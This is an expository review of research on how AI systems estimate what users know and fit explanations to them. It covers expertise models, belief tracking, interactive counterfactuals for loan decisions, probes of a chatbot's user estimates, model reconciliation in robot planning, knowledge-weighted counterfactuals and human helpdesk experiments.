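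The program uses its estimate of expertise to decide how to introduce a fact. It can state the fact plainly ("your opponent picks your next piece") or compare Quarto with another game ("unlike in chess, your opponent picks your next piece"). It predicts how well the user will understand each version, on a scale from 0 to 1, with these formulas:

Plain statement: ½ × (1 + 0.5 × E / c)

Comparison: ½ × (1 + E² / c)

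E is the user's estimated expertise, from 0 to 1, and c is the complexity of the fact, from 1 to 3. For a simple fact (c = 1) and a user with an expertise of 0.3, the plain statement scores 0.575 and the comparison 0.545. At an expertise of 0.8, the plain statement scores 0.70 and the comparison 0.82. The preference switches at an expertise of 0.5. The formulas express the assumption that comparisons help people who know other games and confuse those who don't.

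Robrecht and colleagues tested the program only on simulated users named after *Harry Potter* characters. The explanation took 135 steps on average for "Hermione", who mostly signalled understanding, and 482 for "Neville", who often signalled confusion. The program estimated Hermione's expertise at 0.79 and Neville's at 0.47. Even for Neville, though, it chose comparisons more often than plain statements, so it adapted less than one might expect from these estimates.

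A fifth simulated user changed behaviour every 30 steps. The estimate of expertise dropped quickly when this user began to signal confusion. But it rose only slowly when the user went from slow to clever while inattentive, because the program received little feedback. An expert who says nothing can therefore look like a beginner. Real users may well give a program little feedback. Robrecht and colleagues report that in earlier studies the relative frequency of questions and other substantive feedback reached 0.6 when a person was explaining, but no more than 0.1 when a software agent was.

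Expertise is also very general. Two people with the same expertise score can disagree about everything that matters to an explanation. In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) instead track particular beliefs, using the arguments that a person accepts or puts forward. Their program, Persona, lists every combination of true and false for a set of statements and assigns each a probability of matching the user's view. Their worked example has three statements, which give eight combinations, each with a starting probability of 0.125. The example could describe a dispute over the refused loan.

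The bank argues that the applicant is a risky borrower because she has three loans and anyone with three loans is risky. She rates her confidence in this argument at 0.6. People tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones, so Persona raises her rating to 0.67. The argument holds in two of the eight combinations, so Persona splits the 0.67 probability equally between them, giving each 0.335. It splits the remaining 0.33 equally among the other six, giving each 0.055.

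She replies that she has never missed a payment, that people who never miss payments aren't risky, and that she therefore isn't risky. Persona gives this argument a probability of 0.9. The two combinations in which it holds rise to 0.45 each, and the other six share 0.1 in proportion to what they had before. Adding up the combinations in which each statement is true gives Persona's estimate of what she believes:

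| Statement | At the start | After the bank's argument | After her reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a risky borrower | 50% | 78% | 9% |
| She has three loans | 50% | 78% | 53% |
| She has missed a payment | 50% | 50% | 6% |

The first and third rows look sensible, but the second is clearly wrong. The applicant knows how many loans she has, and she didn't dispute it in her reply. The estimate is wrong because Persona began by treating every combination as equally likely. If the bank had assumed from the start that she knows her own debts, the figure would have stayed at 100%.

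Tang and colleagues tested Persona on data from 184 people who debated with a program about whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. After each round, people ranked four possible views of the venue. Persona predicted these rankings better than two older methods did in every round. It also learned how each person distorts probabilities and adjusted for this. The adjustment improved its predictions in rounds two to four but made no clear difference in round five. It did not improve estimates of how strongly people believed individual arguments.

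The debates were also much more constrained than real ones. Participants chose their replies from three prepared options and rated their confidence in the program's arguments during the debate, so Persona relied partly on people's own reports of what they believed. Tang and colleagues leave translating ordinary language into logic for later work.

### Letting the user steer

Sokol and Flach suggest that a system can avoid much of this work if users shape the explanation themselves. Their Glass-Box, a voice-operated device with a text chat, explains the decisions of a classifier trained on German credit records. The user picks one of ten fictional loan applicants by scanning a printed card and can then change the details, for example by saying "I am 27 years old, not 45".

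The classifier is a decision tree, so Glass-Box can explain a bad credit rating by finding paths that end in a good one and require as few changes to the applicant's details as possible. The user can ask for such an explanation in three ways:

- **"Why?"** gets the shortest counterfactual explanation, such as "had you had two loans instead of three".
- **"Why despite?"** rules out features that the user names. If the applicant can't pay off a loan this year, she can ask why the bank refused her despite her loans, and the answer has to involve something else, such as the amount she asked for.
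- **"Why given?"** requires the answer to involve a feature that the user names. If she is about to get a raise, she can ask for an explanation that includes her income.

She can combine the last two. If she keeps asking, Glass-Box gives her the remaining explanations in turn, which involve more and more changes, and tells her when none are left. She can also ask whether the decision is fair. Glass-Box then looks for a counterfactual explanation that depends on a feature its designers have marked as protected, such as age or gender, and reports unfair treatment if it finds one.

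Glass-Box keeps a simple user model, a record of which features the user has mentioned, in what order and how often. It uses this record to avoid repeating itself and to bring up features the user hasn't considered. But mentioning a feature is weak evidence of what the user believes about it. An applicant who keeps asking about her age may know that it affects the decision, suspect that it does, or be angry that it might.

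The three questions also help most when the user already knows roughly what to ask. The applicant can't ask about a feature if she doesn't know the classifier uses it, and she might give up before Glass-Box gets to it by itself.

Sokol and Flach collected informal comments on Glass-Box from 17 people. Many were satisfied with the answers and said the personalised explanations told them what they wanted to know, unlike the default explanation they got first. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the commenters had all chosen to try the device and nobody measured what they understood.

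Giving users this much control also creates a security problem. An explanation that begins "had you been older than 25" reveals that the tree splits applicants at 25. Someone who asked enough questions could reconstruct the whole tree, then copy it or work out how to cheat it. Sokol and Flach suggest limiting the number of questions from users the bank doesn't trust, or replacing exact figures with phrases like "slightly older". Either measure would make the explanations less useful to an honest applicant.

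### Estimates inside a language model

Chatbots adjust their answers to the user even if nobody has built them a user model. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for the estimate of the user behind these adjustments in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open language model. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, level of education or social class. They then trained probes on the chatbot's internal activity. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each of the numbers inside a model at one moment by a weight and turns the total into a probability, such as the probability that the user is over 64. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

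This alone doesn't show that the chatbot uses the information. So the researchers pushed its internal activity towards a particular type of user and looked at the answers. When they asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct flights. GPT-4 could match the altered answers to the intended type of user for at least 93% of the test questions.

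Chen and colleagues then built TalkTuner, a dashboard next to the chat window that shows the four estimates and lets users change them. Nineteen people used it to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, they were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

The users quickly found stereotypes. A man who hadn't mentioned his gender got suggestions for dresses. When he asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and set his social class to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three people got longer and more detailed answers after they set their gender to male. Another user, a woman, also preferred the answers she got with her gender set to male, and said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile".

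Seven of the 19 participants worried about privacy, and some of them feared that companies would use the estimates for advertising. Five found it uncomfortable to see the estimates. But hiding the dashboard wouldn't remove the estimates, and one participant said she would rather see them and be able to adjust them. A bank would also have reason to look at the estimates, because otherwise neither the bank nor the applicant would find out if the chatbot had classified her as a poor woman and left out some of her options.

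TalkTuner's estimates are also of limited use for fitting explanations, because they describe a user's demographics rather than what she knows. We can't infer from a history degree whether she understands a credit score. The probes were trained on conversations generated by language models, so they may partly detect how those models portray women or poor people. The 19 participants were mostly students and researchers.

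Newer models are better at predicting what someone else will do. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had several models play a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. To do well, the employee must anticipate how the employer will react to the employee's past choices. GPT-5 scored about as well as people, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored clearly worse. Those three improved when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents of different sophistication and beat the human average. But predicting an opponent with two possible moves is much easier than finding out what a stranger believes about credit.

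Some commercial chatbots also keep written notes about their users. OpenAI added this feature to ChatGPT in 2024, and users can read and delete the notes. Such notes are closer to what an explainer needs than demographic categories are, because they can record a particular belief, such as "thinks that checking her credit score lowers it."

### Building understanding together

A group of researchers based mainly at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld, which includes the teams behind SNAPE-PM and the Quarto interviews, thinks all these approaches start from a wrong assumption. The group argues that explainer and explainee construct an explanation together. On this view, a user model that describes the listener in advance describes the wrong thing, because both her understanding and what needs explaining change as the two talk.

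The loan applicant might first ask why the bank refused her. Once she hears that her three loans were the reason, she may want to know which one to pay off first. If she then learns that the classifier also counts her new job, she may want to know whether that is legal. The bank couldn't have put this last question in her profile beforehand, because she didn't have it yet. By asking, objecting or looking lost, she helps the explainer choose what to say next, as the matchers did in the tangram task.

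This is a good argument against a profile that never changes, but it doesn't show that a system can do without an estimate of the listener's understanding. The explainer's first sentence has to assume the listener knows something, if only the language and the meaning of the word "loan". The students who explained Quarto had assumptions about their listeners before meeting them. In the group's own account of joint explanation, the explainer also brings such an estimate to the conversation, compares it with what the listener should come to understand, and corrects it from the listener's reactions. Robrecht and colleagues, who also think explanations are built jointly, write that researchers need to pay more attention to how such an estimate begins.

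The starting estimate matters less if the first sentence works for more than one kind of listener. The New Yorkers in the postcard experiment did this by giving a landmark's name together with a description. A bank could write to an applicant, "Your debt-to-income ratio, the share of your monthly pay that goes on repayments, was too high." If she writes back about the ratio, she probably knew the term or has just learned it. If she asks what counts as a repayment, the bank knows what to explain next.

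## How can a system compute an explanation that fits the user's beliefs?

Even with a good user model, a system still has to choose what to say. The user's beliefs may differ from the system's information in many places, and most of those differences are irrelevant to the question. Model reconciliation, a method from robotics, looks for a small set of corrections to an observer's beliefs that would make the robot's behaviour look sensible to them. Another method, for explaining classifiers, searches for a counterfactual explanation in the usual way but adds a penalty for changing features the user doesn't know about.

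### Why a sensible plan can look foolish

A planning program starts from a description of the current situation, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions that must hold before the robot can take it, effects on the world, and a cost. The program searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest cost. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, or infinity if the robot can't take one of the actions because its preconditions don't hold.

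Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, object that earlier programs mostly justified their plans by their own description of the task, which they call a soliloquy. This may be enough for an engineer who knows the robot thoroughly, but other people have different beliefs about what the robot can do and needs to do. The paper therefore uses two models. The robot's model, M^R, is the description its planning program uses. The human's model, M^H, is what the person believes about the robot's situation, goal and actions.

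Write C(π, M) for what a plan π would cost if model M were true, and C\*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot follows a plan π\* that is the cheapest in its own model:

C(π\*, M^R) = C\*(M^R)

The plan looks odd to a person whose own model contains a cheaper one:

C(π\*, M^H) > C\*(M^H)

An explanation is a set of corrections that bring parts of the person's model into line with the robot's. If M̂ is the person's model afterwards, the explanation is complete when

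C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

The person can no longer think of a better plan. M̂ may still contain many mistakes, as long as they don't affect this plan.

### The robot that tucks in its arm

The Fetch is a wheeled robot with one arm. Suppose a user asks it to move a block to another part of the room. The robot picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives over and puts the block down. The user can't see why it bothered with the arm. She doesn't know three facts that the robot's model contains:

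- **A.** The robot has to tuck in its arm before driving.
- **B.** It has to lower its torso before driving.
- **C.** Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot might topple over if it ignored A and B. The user thinks that the robot can drive in any posture, and that lowering the torso is always a separate action. If every action costs 1, she expects a plan that costs 3 (pick up, drive, put down), and the robot's plan costs 4. There are eight possible sets of corrections, including the empty one:

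| What the user learns | Cheapest plan in her corrected model | Cost of the robot's plan in that model | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 | No |
| A | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| B | 4 | Infinite | No |
| C | 3 | 4 | No |
| A and B | 5 | Infinite | No |
| A and C | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| B and C | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 4 | 4 | Yes |

Correction A is enough by itself. Chakraborti and colleagues call the smallest set of corrections that works a minimally complete explanation. They compare leaving out the other corrections to teaching Newtonian physics at school and leaving relativity for university.

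But this explanation can stop working when the user learns more about the robot. If she later reads in the manual that it must lower its torso (B), she will think that it has to tuck its arm and then crouch as well, so the plan she accepted will look impossible. A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this problem because it is the smallest set of corrections that stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the user learns about. For the Fetch, the paper gives B and C as this set.

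The table shows that A and C would also work, and they seem the better choice. A user who knows only B and C could object that the robot might as well have crouched and left its arm as it was, which also has a cost of 4. The completeness condition rules out plans with a lower cost but allows others with the same cost, so an explanation can meet it and still leave a reasonable "why" question unanswered.

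Two simpler kinds of explanation need no search. A plan patch lists every difference that concerns an action in the plan, and a model patch lists every difference. For the Fetch, both contain A, B and C. Suppose the user also believes the robot can throw blocks across the room. A plan patch wouldn't mention this, because throwing isn't part of the plan, so she would still think throwing was the better plan. A model patch would correct her, but it would also correct anything she had wrong about how the robot charges its battery.

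| Explanation | Always complete? | Stays complete as the user learns more? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | No | No | Can include irrelevant facts and miss relevant ones |
| Model patch | Yes | Yes | Can be very long |
| Minimally complete | Yes | Not always | Slow to compute |
| Minimally monotonic | Yes | Yes | Usually slower still |

### Searching through possible models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the human's model and makes one correction at a time. It tries all single corrections before any pairs, all pairs before any triples, and so on, so the first complete explanation it finds is also the smallest. To save time, it first tries corrections to actions that appear in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would expect.

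For a minimally monotonic explanation, the search runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the robot's model, where the plan is known to be optimal, and puts the person's mistakes back one by one to see how many can stay. If putting back a mistake means the plan is no longer optimal, the program can skip every larger set that contains that mistake. In the Fetch example, the plan is no longer optimal if the user doesn't know about C, so every explanation of this kind must include C.

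Each step of the search takes a lot of computation because the program has to solve a whole planning problem to check whether the robot's plan is still optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on standard planning puzzles after deleting random preconditions and effects from the human's model. In puzzles about stacking blocks and about a planetary rover, with ten differences between the models, one to three corrections were enough for a complete explanation, and one to five for a monotonic one. In puzzles about delivering packages, however, the smallest complete explanation had to include four or five of the five differences.

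Search time for one block-stacking problem rose from 18 seconds with three differences to 109 seconds with five, 10 minutes with seven and almost two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the full check with rougher tests, such as whether each action in the plan contributes to a later one. In two of the delivery problems, this version returned three corrections where the smallest complete explanation had five, so the person could still have found a better plan.

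### Changing the behaviour instead

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what people expect. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, treat conforming to expectations and changing them as two uses of the same estimate of the human's model. Researchers call the first explicable planning. The robot looks for a plan that works in its own model and costs close to the minimum in the human's:

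C(π, M^H) ≈ C\*(M^H)

Doing what the user expects can waste a lot of effort. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) gives the example of a Mars rover that has just been upgraded to carry all its samples at once. A Martian who has spied on the old version expects it to collect and report soil and rock samples before it takes any photograph. The rover could take the photograph right away, or it could first go through five unnecessary steps to avoid alarming the Martian.

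Sometimes no plan fully matches the user's expectations. In another of the paper's examples, a robot has to take a photograph inside a collapsed building while a commander outside follows on an old map. The route the commander expects is blocked. The robot's easiest route goes through openings left by the collapse, but to justify it the robot would have to make three corrections to the map. The robot could instead clear the rubble from a corridor that the commander knows about. This takes more work but needs only one correction, that the expected route is blocked.

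The paper's program, MEGA, chooses between such options by minimising

number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan

The extra cost is measured against the robot's lowest-cost plan, and α sets how much each unit of extra cost counts relative to one more correction. The paper reports averages for three kinds of plan in a search-and-rescue game. Balanced plans are compromises between the robot's lowest-cost plan and the one people expect. The last three columns apply the formula to these averages.

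| Plan | Corrections | Plan cost | Score if α = 0.1 | Score if α = 0.3 | Score if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |

The robot chooses the plan with the lowest score, so it would behave as people expect when α is 0.1, compromise when α is 0.3, and follow its own lowest-cost plan when α is 1. It would switch between these behaviors at about 0.13 and 0.5. The averages come from different sets of problems, so these thresholds only illustrate how the formula works. Still, the averages show how much avoiding any explanation can add to a plan's cost, since the explicable plans cost almost three times as much as the robot's lowest-cost ones.

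### What people did with the corrections

In a follow-up paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas on people in two studies. In the first, 22 people played the robot in the collapsed building. They saw the true map and a teammate's outdated one, and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the teammate's map. Twelve people had to show that the route worked and was the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten had to do the same with as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

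People did produce the same explanations as the program, but mainly when told to be brief. They were also more sure that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes. Some compared the route with a specific alternative that the teammate might have in mind, or worked out the cost of each. Others left out changes that a teammate could infer afterwards. For example, someone who sees the robot come through a corridor they thought was blocked will realise that it wasn't.

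In the second study, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 of the robot's routes and judged whether each was the best route or just one that worked. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly. They could also tell when a plan patch had shown only that a route worked. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

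People still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already the best one on their own map. They wouldn't need one if they could find the best route in their heads, as the theory assumes, but real people find this hard and want to check. The scoring also encouraged caution, because participants believed they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible route.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites map studies of this kind as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans. The studies show that people can use such corrections. But every explanation given in the second study was based on the differences between the two maps, so the study couldn't compare this style of explanation with any other. The researchers had also drawn the participants' maps, which guaranteed that the robot's record of their beliefs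 was accurate.

The order of the corrections may matter too. In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) give the example of Monica, who tells her friend Amy that the car is ready and the rain will stop soon, and then that the shops are closed for a holiday. By then Amy has planned a shopping trip. The researchers think people revise their plans after every piece of news. They studied this with a game about escaping from a damaged nuclear plant. Some people explained the hazards to a person inside, and the researchers trained a program on the orders these explainers chose. Other people then played the person inside.

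Of the players who got the hazards in the program's order, 26 out of 27 found the right route, compared with 41 out of 48 who got them in random order and 8 out of 12 who got them by distance from the start. The gap between the first two groups could be chance. The program's order also led to lower ratings of mental workload, and this is better evidence because the difference was statistically significant. However, the researchers discarded nearly half the responses, including those that took over four minutes. If a bad order slowed people down, the remaining groups aren't quite comparable.

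### When the human's model is uncertain

Model reconciliation needs the human's model as an input, written in the same formal language as the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues say they assume this model is available so that they can concentrate on the explanations. This assumption is the weakest part of the method because it is hard to find out what a user believes.

When the user's beliefs are uncertain, a system can give a "conformant" explanation, which *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* describes as one that works for more than one candidate model. Suppose the Fetch's user may know nothing about driving posture, or may already know B, that the torso must be low. Correction A would satisfy the first user, but the second would still think the plan impossible because she doesn't know C, that tucking in the arm lowers the torso. Giving both A and C works for either user, though each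 hears one correction she didn't need.

Vasileiou and Yeoh (2023), in *PLEASE*, point out that a cautious system has a different problem. If it records only what it is sure the user knows, the record will be almost empty and the explanations will be far too long. They suggest that the system should also use a list of terms the user is familiar with, even if it doesn't know what the user believes about them. Their program can then remove an unfamiliar term by merging the statements that contain it. A bank might start with these four statements:

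1. The applicant has three loans.
2. Anyone with three loans has a high debt-service ratio.
3. The applicant changed jobs recently.
4. The bank refuses anyone who changed jobs recently and has a high debt-service ratio.

If she doesn't know the term "debt-service ratio", the program can merge statements 2 and 4 into "the bank refuses anyone who changed jobs recently and has three loans". This shorter explanation still implies that the bank will refuse her.

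Vasileiou and Yeoh tried this on 120 people, who read a robot's explanation with Greek letters in place of some terms. Participants learned what one, two or three of the letters meant. Half of them got a version that used only the letters they knew, and the other half got the full version. Among participants who knew two letters, the adapted version scored 4.45 out of 5 for helping them understand, and the full version scored 2.60. The advantage was smaller among those who knew three letters, with a statistically clear difference on only three of the seven questions. However, few people would give a high rating to an explanation full of symbols they don't understand, and the study didn't test what participants had understood.

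A user's question also reveals something about the user's model. Someone who asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" evidently believes that there is such a cup and that the robot should be able to pick it up. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use this idea in a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. A language model picks out the object and the action in the question and compares them with the robot's own records. It can find these differences:

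- The robot has no information about that kind of object.
- It has information about the object but hasn't detected one in the room.
- It has no program for the action.
- It could normally carry out the action, but a precondition is missing. For example, it may have to grasp the bottle before it can pour.

If the system finds no difference, it reports that the action is possible. It doesn't need a list of the user's beliefs, because it only has to explain the belief revealed by the user's question.

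The user can also correct the robot. If it refuses to open a drawer because its records say the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system changes the record. In tests of 40 situations on a simulated robot, the system was right every time when the problem was an undetected object and 79% of the time when it was a missing precondition. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes mistook it for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the 79% to 92%. One of the researchers and the same language model graded the answers. The researchers haven't yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

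Chakraborti and colleagues' original method corrects only the person's model. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dialogue in which neither side starts with the correct model. The dialogue begins when the person interrupts or does something that the robot's program didn't predict. A language model then identifies which side lacks which fact. If the person lacks a fact, the robot supplies it and asks the person to repeat it. The dialogue ends when each side can predict closely enough what the other will do.

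A bank could use something like this if the applicant had paid off one of her three loans last week and its records still showed all three. But accurate predictions don't prove that the shared model is true, since she and the bank could both be wrong about the same loan. The proposal describes an experiment in which a person and a robot organise a dinner party, but reports no results. Both sides would get incomplete but correct information, so the experiment wouldn't show what happens when they contradict each other.

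### Adding the user's knowledge to the search for a counterfactual

Unlike a planner's model, a bank's loan classifier has no preconditions or actions to correct. The usual way to find a counterfactual explanation for a classifier's output is to look for the smallest change to a person's details that would change the output. That change may involve features the person has never heard of. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient at risk of diabetes who may not understand an explanation in terms of blood sugar and carbohydrates, but would understand that he needs to run for 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg.

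Their general method chooses the explanation e that minimises

agg(penalty(e), incompatibility(e, E))

The penalty is whatever the explainer would have minimised anyway. E stands for the user's knowledge, the incompatibility measures how badly the explanation fits it, and agg is a rule for combining the two numbers. In their program for counterfactual explanations, KICE, E is a list of features the user knows about. If x is the person's actual details and e is the changed version, the program minimises

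cost(e) = Σ (xᵢ − eᵢ)² over all features + λ × Σ (xᵢ − eᵢ)² over features not in E

It considers only versions that change the classifier's output. The first sum is the penalty and the second is the incompatibility. A change to a familiar feature therefore counts once, and a change to an unfamiliar one counts 1 + λ times.

Suppose the loan applicant knows about her income, her loans and how long she has been in her job. She doesn't know about credit utilisation, the share of her credit card limits that she is using. The bank puts all the features on a common scale and finds two changes that would each have got her the loan:

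- **Cards and job:** she uses 50% of her card limits instead of 70% (0.8 units) and has been in her job for three months longer (0.6 units).
- **One loan fewer:** she has two loans instead of three (1.4 units).

The first option has a penalty of 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00. Its incompatibility is 0.8² = 0.64, because only the change in utilisation is unfamiliar. The second option has a penalty of 1.4² = 1.96 and an incompatibility of 0.

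| λ | Cost of "cards and job" | Cost of "one loan fewer" | KICE prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.96 | Cards and job |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.96 | Cards and job |
| 1.5 | 1.96 | 1.96 | Either |
| 2 | 2.28 | 1.96 | One loan fewer |

With λ above 1.5, the applicant gets the explanation that she can understand straight away, but the penalty rises from 1.00 to 1.96. The actual difference in effort could be larger or smaller, because the formula measures distance on the bank's scale rather than effort. Paying off a car loan might take her two years, while she could bring her card balance down by Christmas if somebody told her what credit utilisation was.

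### What the extra weight costs

A real search has far more than two candidates. KICE generates random points around the applicant's details, starting close and widening the search until it finds a point where the classifier's output changes. The search reaches farther along familiar features than along unfamiliar ones, for example twice as far if λ is 3.

Jeyasothy and colleagues tested KICE on three standard data sets: Boston house prices, breast cancer cases and an artificial set called half-moons. They compared it with a method that finds the closest counterfactual and with one that can change only familiar features. This table gives average results relative to the closest counterfactual.

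| Data | λ | Increase in penalty with KICE | Reduction in incompatibility with KICE | Increase in penalty with familiar features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 4 | 31% | 43% | 363% |
| Boston | 1 | 16% | 81% | 53% |
| Breast cancer | 6 | 22% | 83% | 154% |

On the two realistic data sets, KICE removed most of the reliance on unfamiliar features with a modest increase in the penalty. Banning unfamiliar features increased the penalty much more and sometimes made an explanation impossible, because changing only the familiar features could not alter the output in 20% of the half-moons cases and 11% of the breast cancer cases. KICE can still return an answer in such cases because it discourages unfamiliar features without forbidding them.

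These figures don't measure whether people understand the explanations, because no people took part in the experiments. The researchers simulated each user's knowledge by training a small decision tree on the data and listing the features it used. They also picked values of λ that gave interesting results. A bank would have to set λ for real customers, and the experiments offer little guidance on how to do that.

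Explanations may not always need to stick to familiar features. Jeyasothy and colleagues note that the incompatibility term can also be reversed to favour features the user doesn't already have in mind. This suits someone who wants to learn something, and it resembles the novelty that Sokol and Flach want to balance against coherence. With the term reversed, the applicant would hear about her credit utilisation, whereas with the original term and a high λ she might never find out that the classifier uses it.

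Later work extends the method. Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Personalising Post Hoc Explanations through User Knowledge Integration*, apply it to surrogate models, which are simple imitations of a classifier produced by methods like LIME. *Intégration de connaissances en XAI avec les intégrales de Gödel* looks for a more expressive way to combine the two terms than a weighted sum. *Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences* does something similar for rule-based explanations, with weights that reflect the user's expertise and background knowledge.

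### Familiar features and surprising claims

KICE uses a list of features the user knows, while model reconciliation requires a full set of the user's beliefs. The list is easier to obtain, but it can't be used to tell whether an explanation contradicts those beliefs. For example, the explanation could be that the bank would have approved the applicant if she had asked for a larger loan. She knows what a loan amount is, so this explanation has an incompatibility of 0, and KICE would treat it as an ideal fit even though it is the opposite of what she believes about lending.

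To detect the clash, the system would need to record a rule such as "larger loans are harder to get". Jeyasothy (2024), in *Génération d'explications post-hoc personnalisées*, takes a step toward this with rKICE, a version of KICE that accepts the user's knowledge as rules. With such a rule, a program could predict that the explanation will surprise the user. It would still have to choose between an explanation that the user will find easy to believe and one that tells them something odd but important about the classifier.

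## Do people understand better when explanations are fitted to what they know?

The loan applicant may not learn the most from an explanation she finds easy to believe. If we define a good explanation as one that fits, as Martens and colleagues propose, no experiment could show that fit is useless. A useful experiment would test whether people who get a fitted explanation end up knowing more, or deciding better, than people who get another true explanation of the same thing.

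Researchers have counted different things as success. *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), a set of principles drawn from psychology, separates four questions: whether the explanation meets general standards such as succinctness, whether users find it satisfying, whether they really understand it, and whether their performance improves. Trust is separate from all four, and users can lose it after a single odd failure. The applicant might like the bank's letter and trust the bank more because of it, but still be unable to predict whether the bank would lend to her sister.

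### Advisers who knew whom they were writing to

The best evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased Communication Between Experts and Laypersons* (Wittwer, 2005) describes experiments with an online helpdesk at the University of Freiburg. In the first, 60 computer science students each advised one student of psychology or the humanities through typed messages, with the two in separate rooms. The layperson sent six prepared questions, such as what an FTP server is, or why a web page made of several frames prints only one of them. The layperson could reply to the answers as often as they liked.

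All the laypeople had taken tests of computer and internet knowledge. A third of the advisers saw the results on their screens, along with ratings of how well the layperson knew two technical terms related to the current question. Another third saw no scores. The rest saw scores drawn at random from those of earlier laypeople, to check whether any scores, even someone else's, would help merely by reminding advisers that they were writing to someone who knew less than they did.

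The laypeople tried to answer the six questions themselves before and after the exchange. Raters who didn't know which group each layperson was in marked each answer from 0 to 3.

| What the adviser saw | Average mark before | Average mark after | Gain | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layperson's own scores | 0.46 | 1.97 | 1.52 | 2.15 |
| No scores | 0.68 | 1.66 | 0.99 | 4.35 |
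| Random scores | 0.58 | 1.37 | 0.80 | 4.70 |

Laypeople gained most, and asked about half as many questions, when the adviser saw the laypeople's actual scores. They gained 0.72 marks more than laypeople whose adviser saw random scores, a large effect of about one standard deviation. Reminding advisers that they had an audience did not help by itself. The group with random scores gained 0.19 marks less than the group with no scores, a difference that could easily be chance.

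The advantage of showing advisers real scores rather than no scores is less certain than it looks in the table. The laypeople whose advisers saw their real scores started with the lowest marks, so they had more room to improve. Their final marks were only 0.31 higher than those of laypeople whose advisers saw no scores, and chance could explain a gap of that size between groups of 20. However, in an earlier experiment by Nückles and Stürz, where laypeople rated their own knowledge, they also learned more, and asked half as many questions, when advisers saw the ratings.

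*Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge* (Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl, 2004), a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that advisers tended to write longer rather than shorter answers for people whose displayed scores were lower, apparently to give them more context. The correlation was weak (−0.32), so displayed knowledge accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in length. Wittwer and colleagues suspect that advisers also used the scores in more specific ways, such as to decide whether a term needed introducing.

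### Wrong in a known direction

A second experiment, with 45 new pairs, tested what happens when advisers overestimate or underestimate how much the person they are helping knows. Wittwer accepted only laypeople with middling scores (5 to 8 of the 12 items on each test). Some advisers saw the layperson's true knowledge level on a six-point scale. Others saw a level two points too high or two points too low, so that someone whose knowledge was "rather low" appeared as "high" or "very low".

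| Level shown to the adviser | Knowledge gained (out of 18) | Technical terms in the explanations | Questions about what the adviser had written | Questions asking for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 8.47 | 15.6 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Too high | 6.23 | 19.9 | 2.40 | 1.40 |
| Too low | 6.37 | 11.1 | 0.87 | 2.00 |

The advisers evidently believed the scores, because they used almost twice as many technical terms with people they thought were knowledgeable as with people they thought were beginners. Laypeople whose knowledge the advisers overestimated often had to ask what something meant. One adviser explained a program called Secure Shell in terms of command lines and UNIX, and the layperson wrote back asking what it meant to execute a command line in UNIX.

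The people whose knowledge was underestimated got the plainest explanations and had little trouble following them, but they learned about as little as the people whose explanations were too hard for them. If plain language were all that mattered, the underestimated group should have learned the most. Wittwer attributes the result to their not hearing enough that was new to them.

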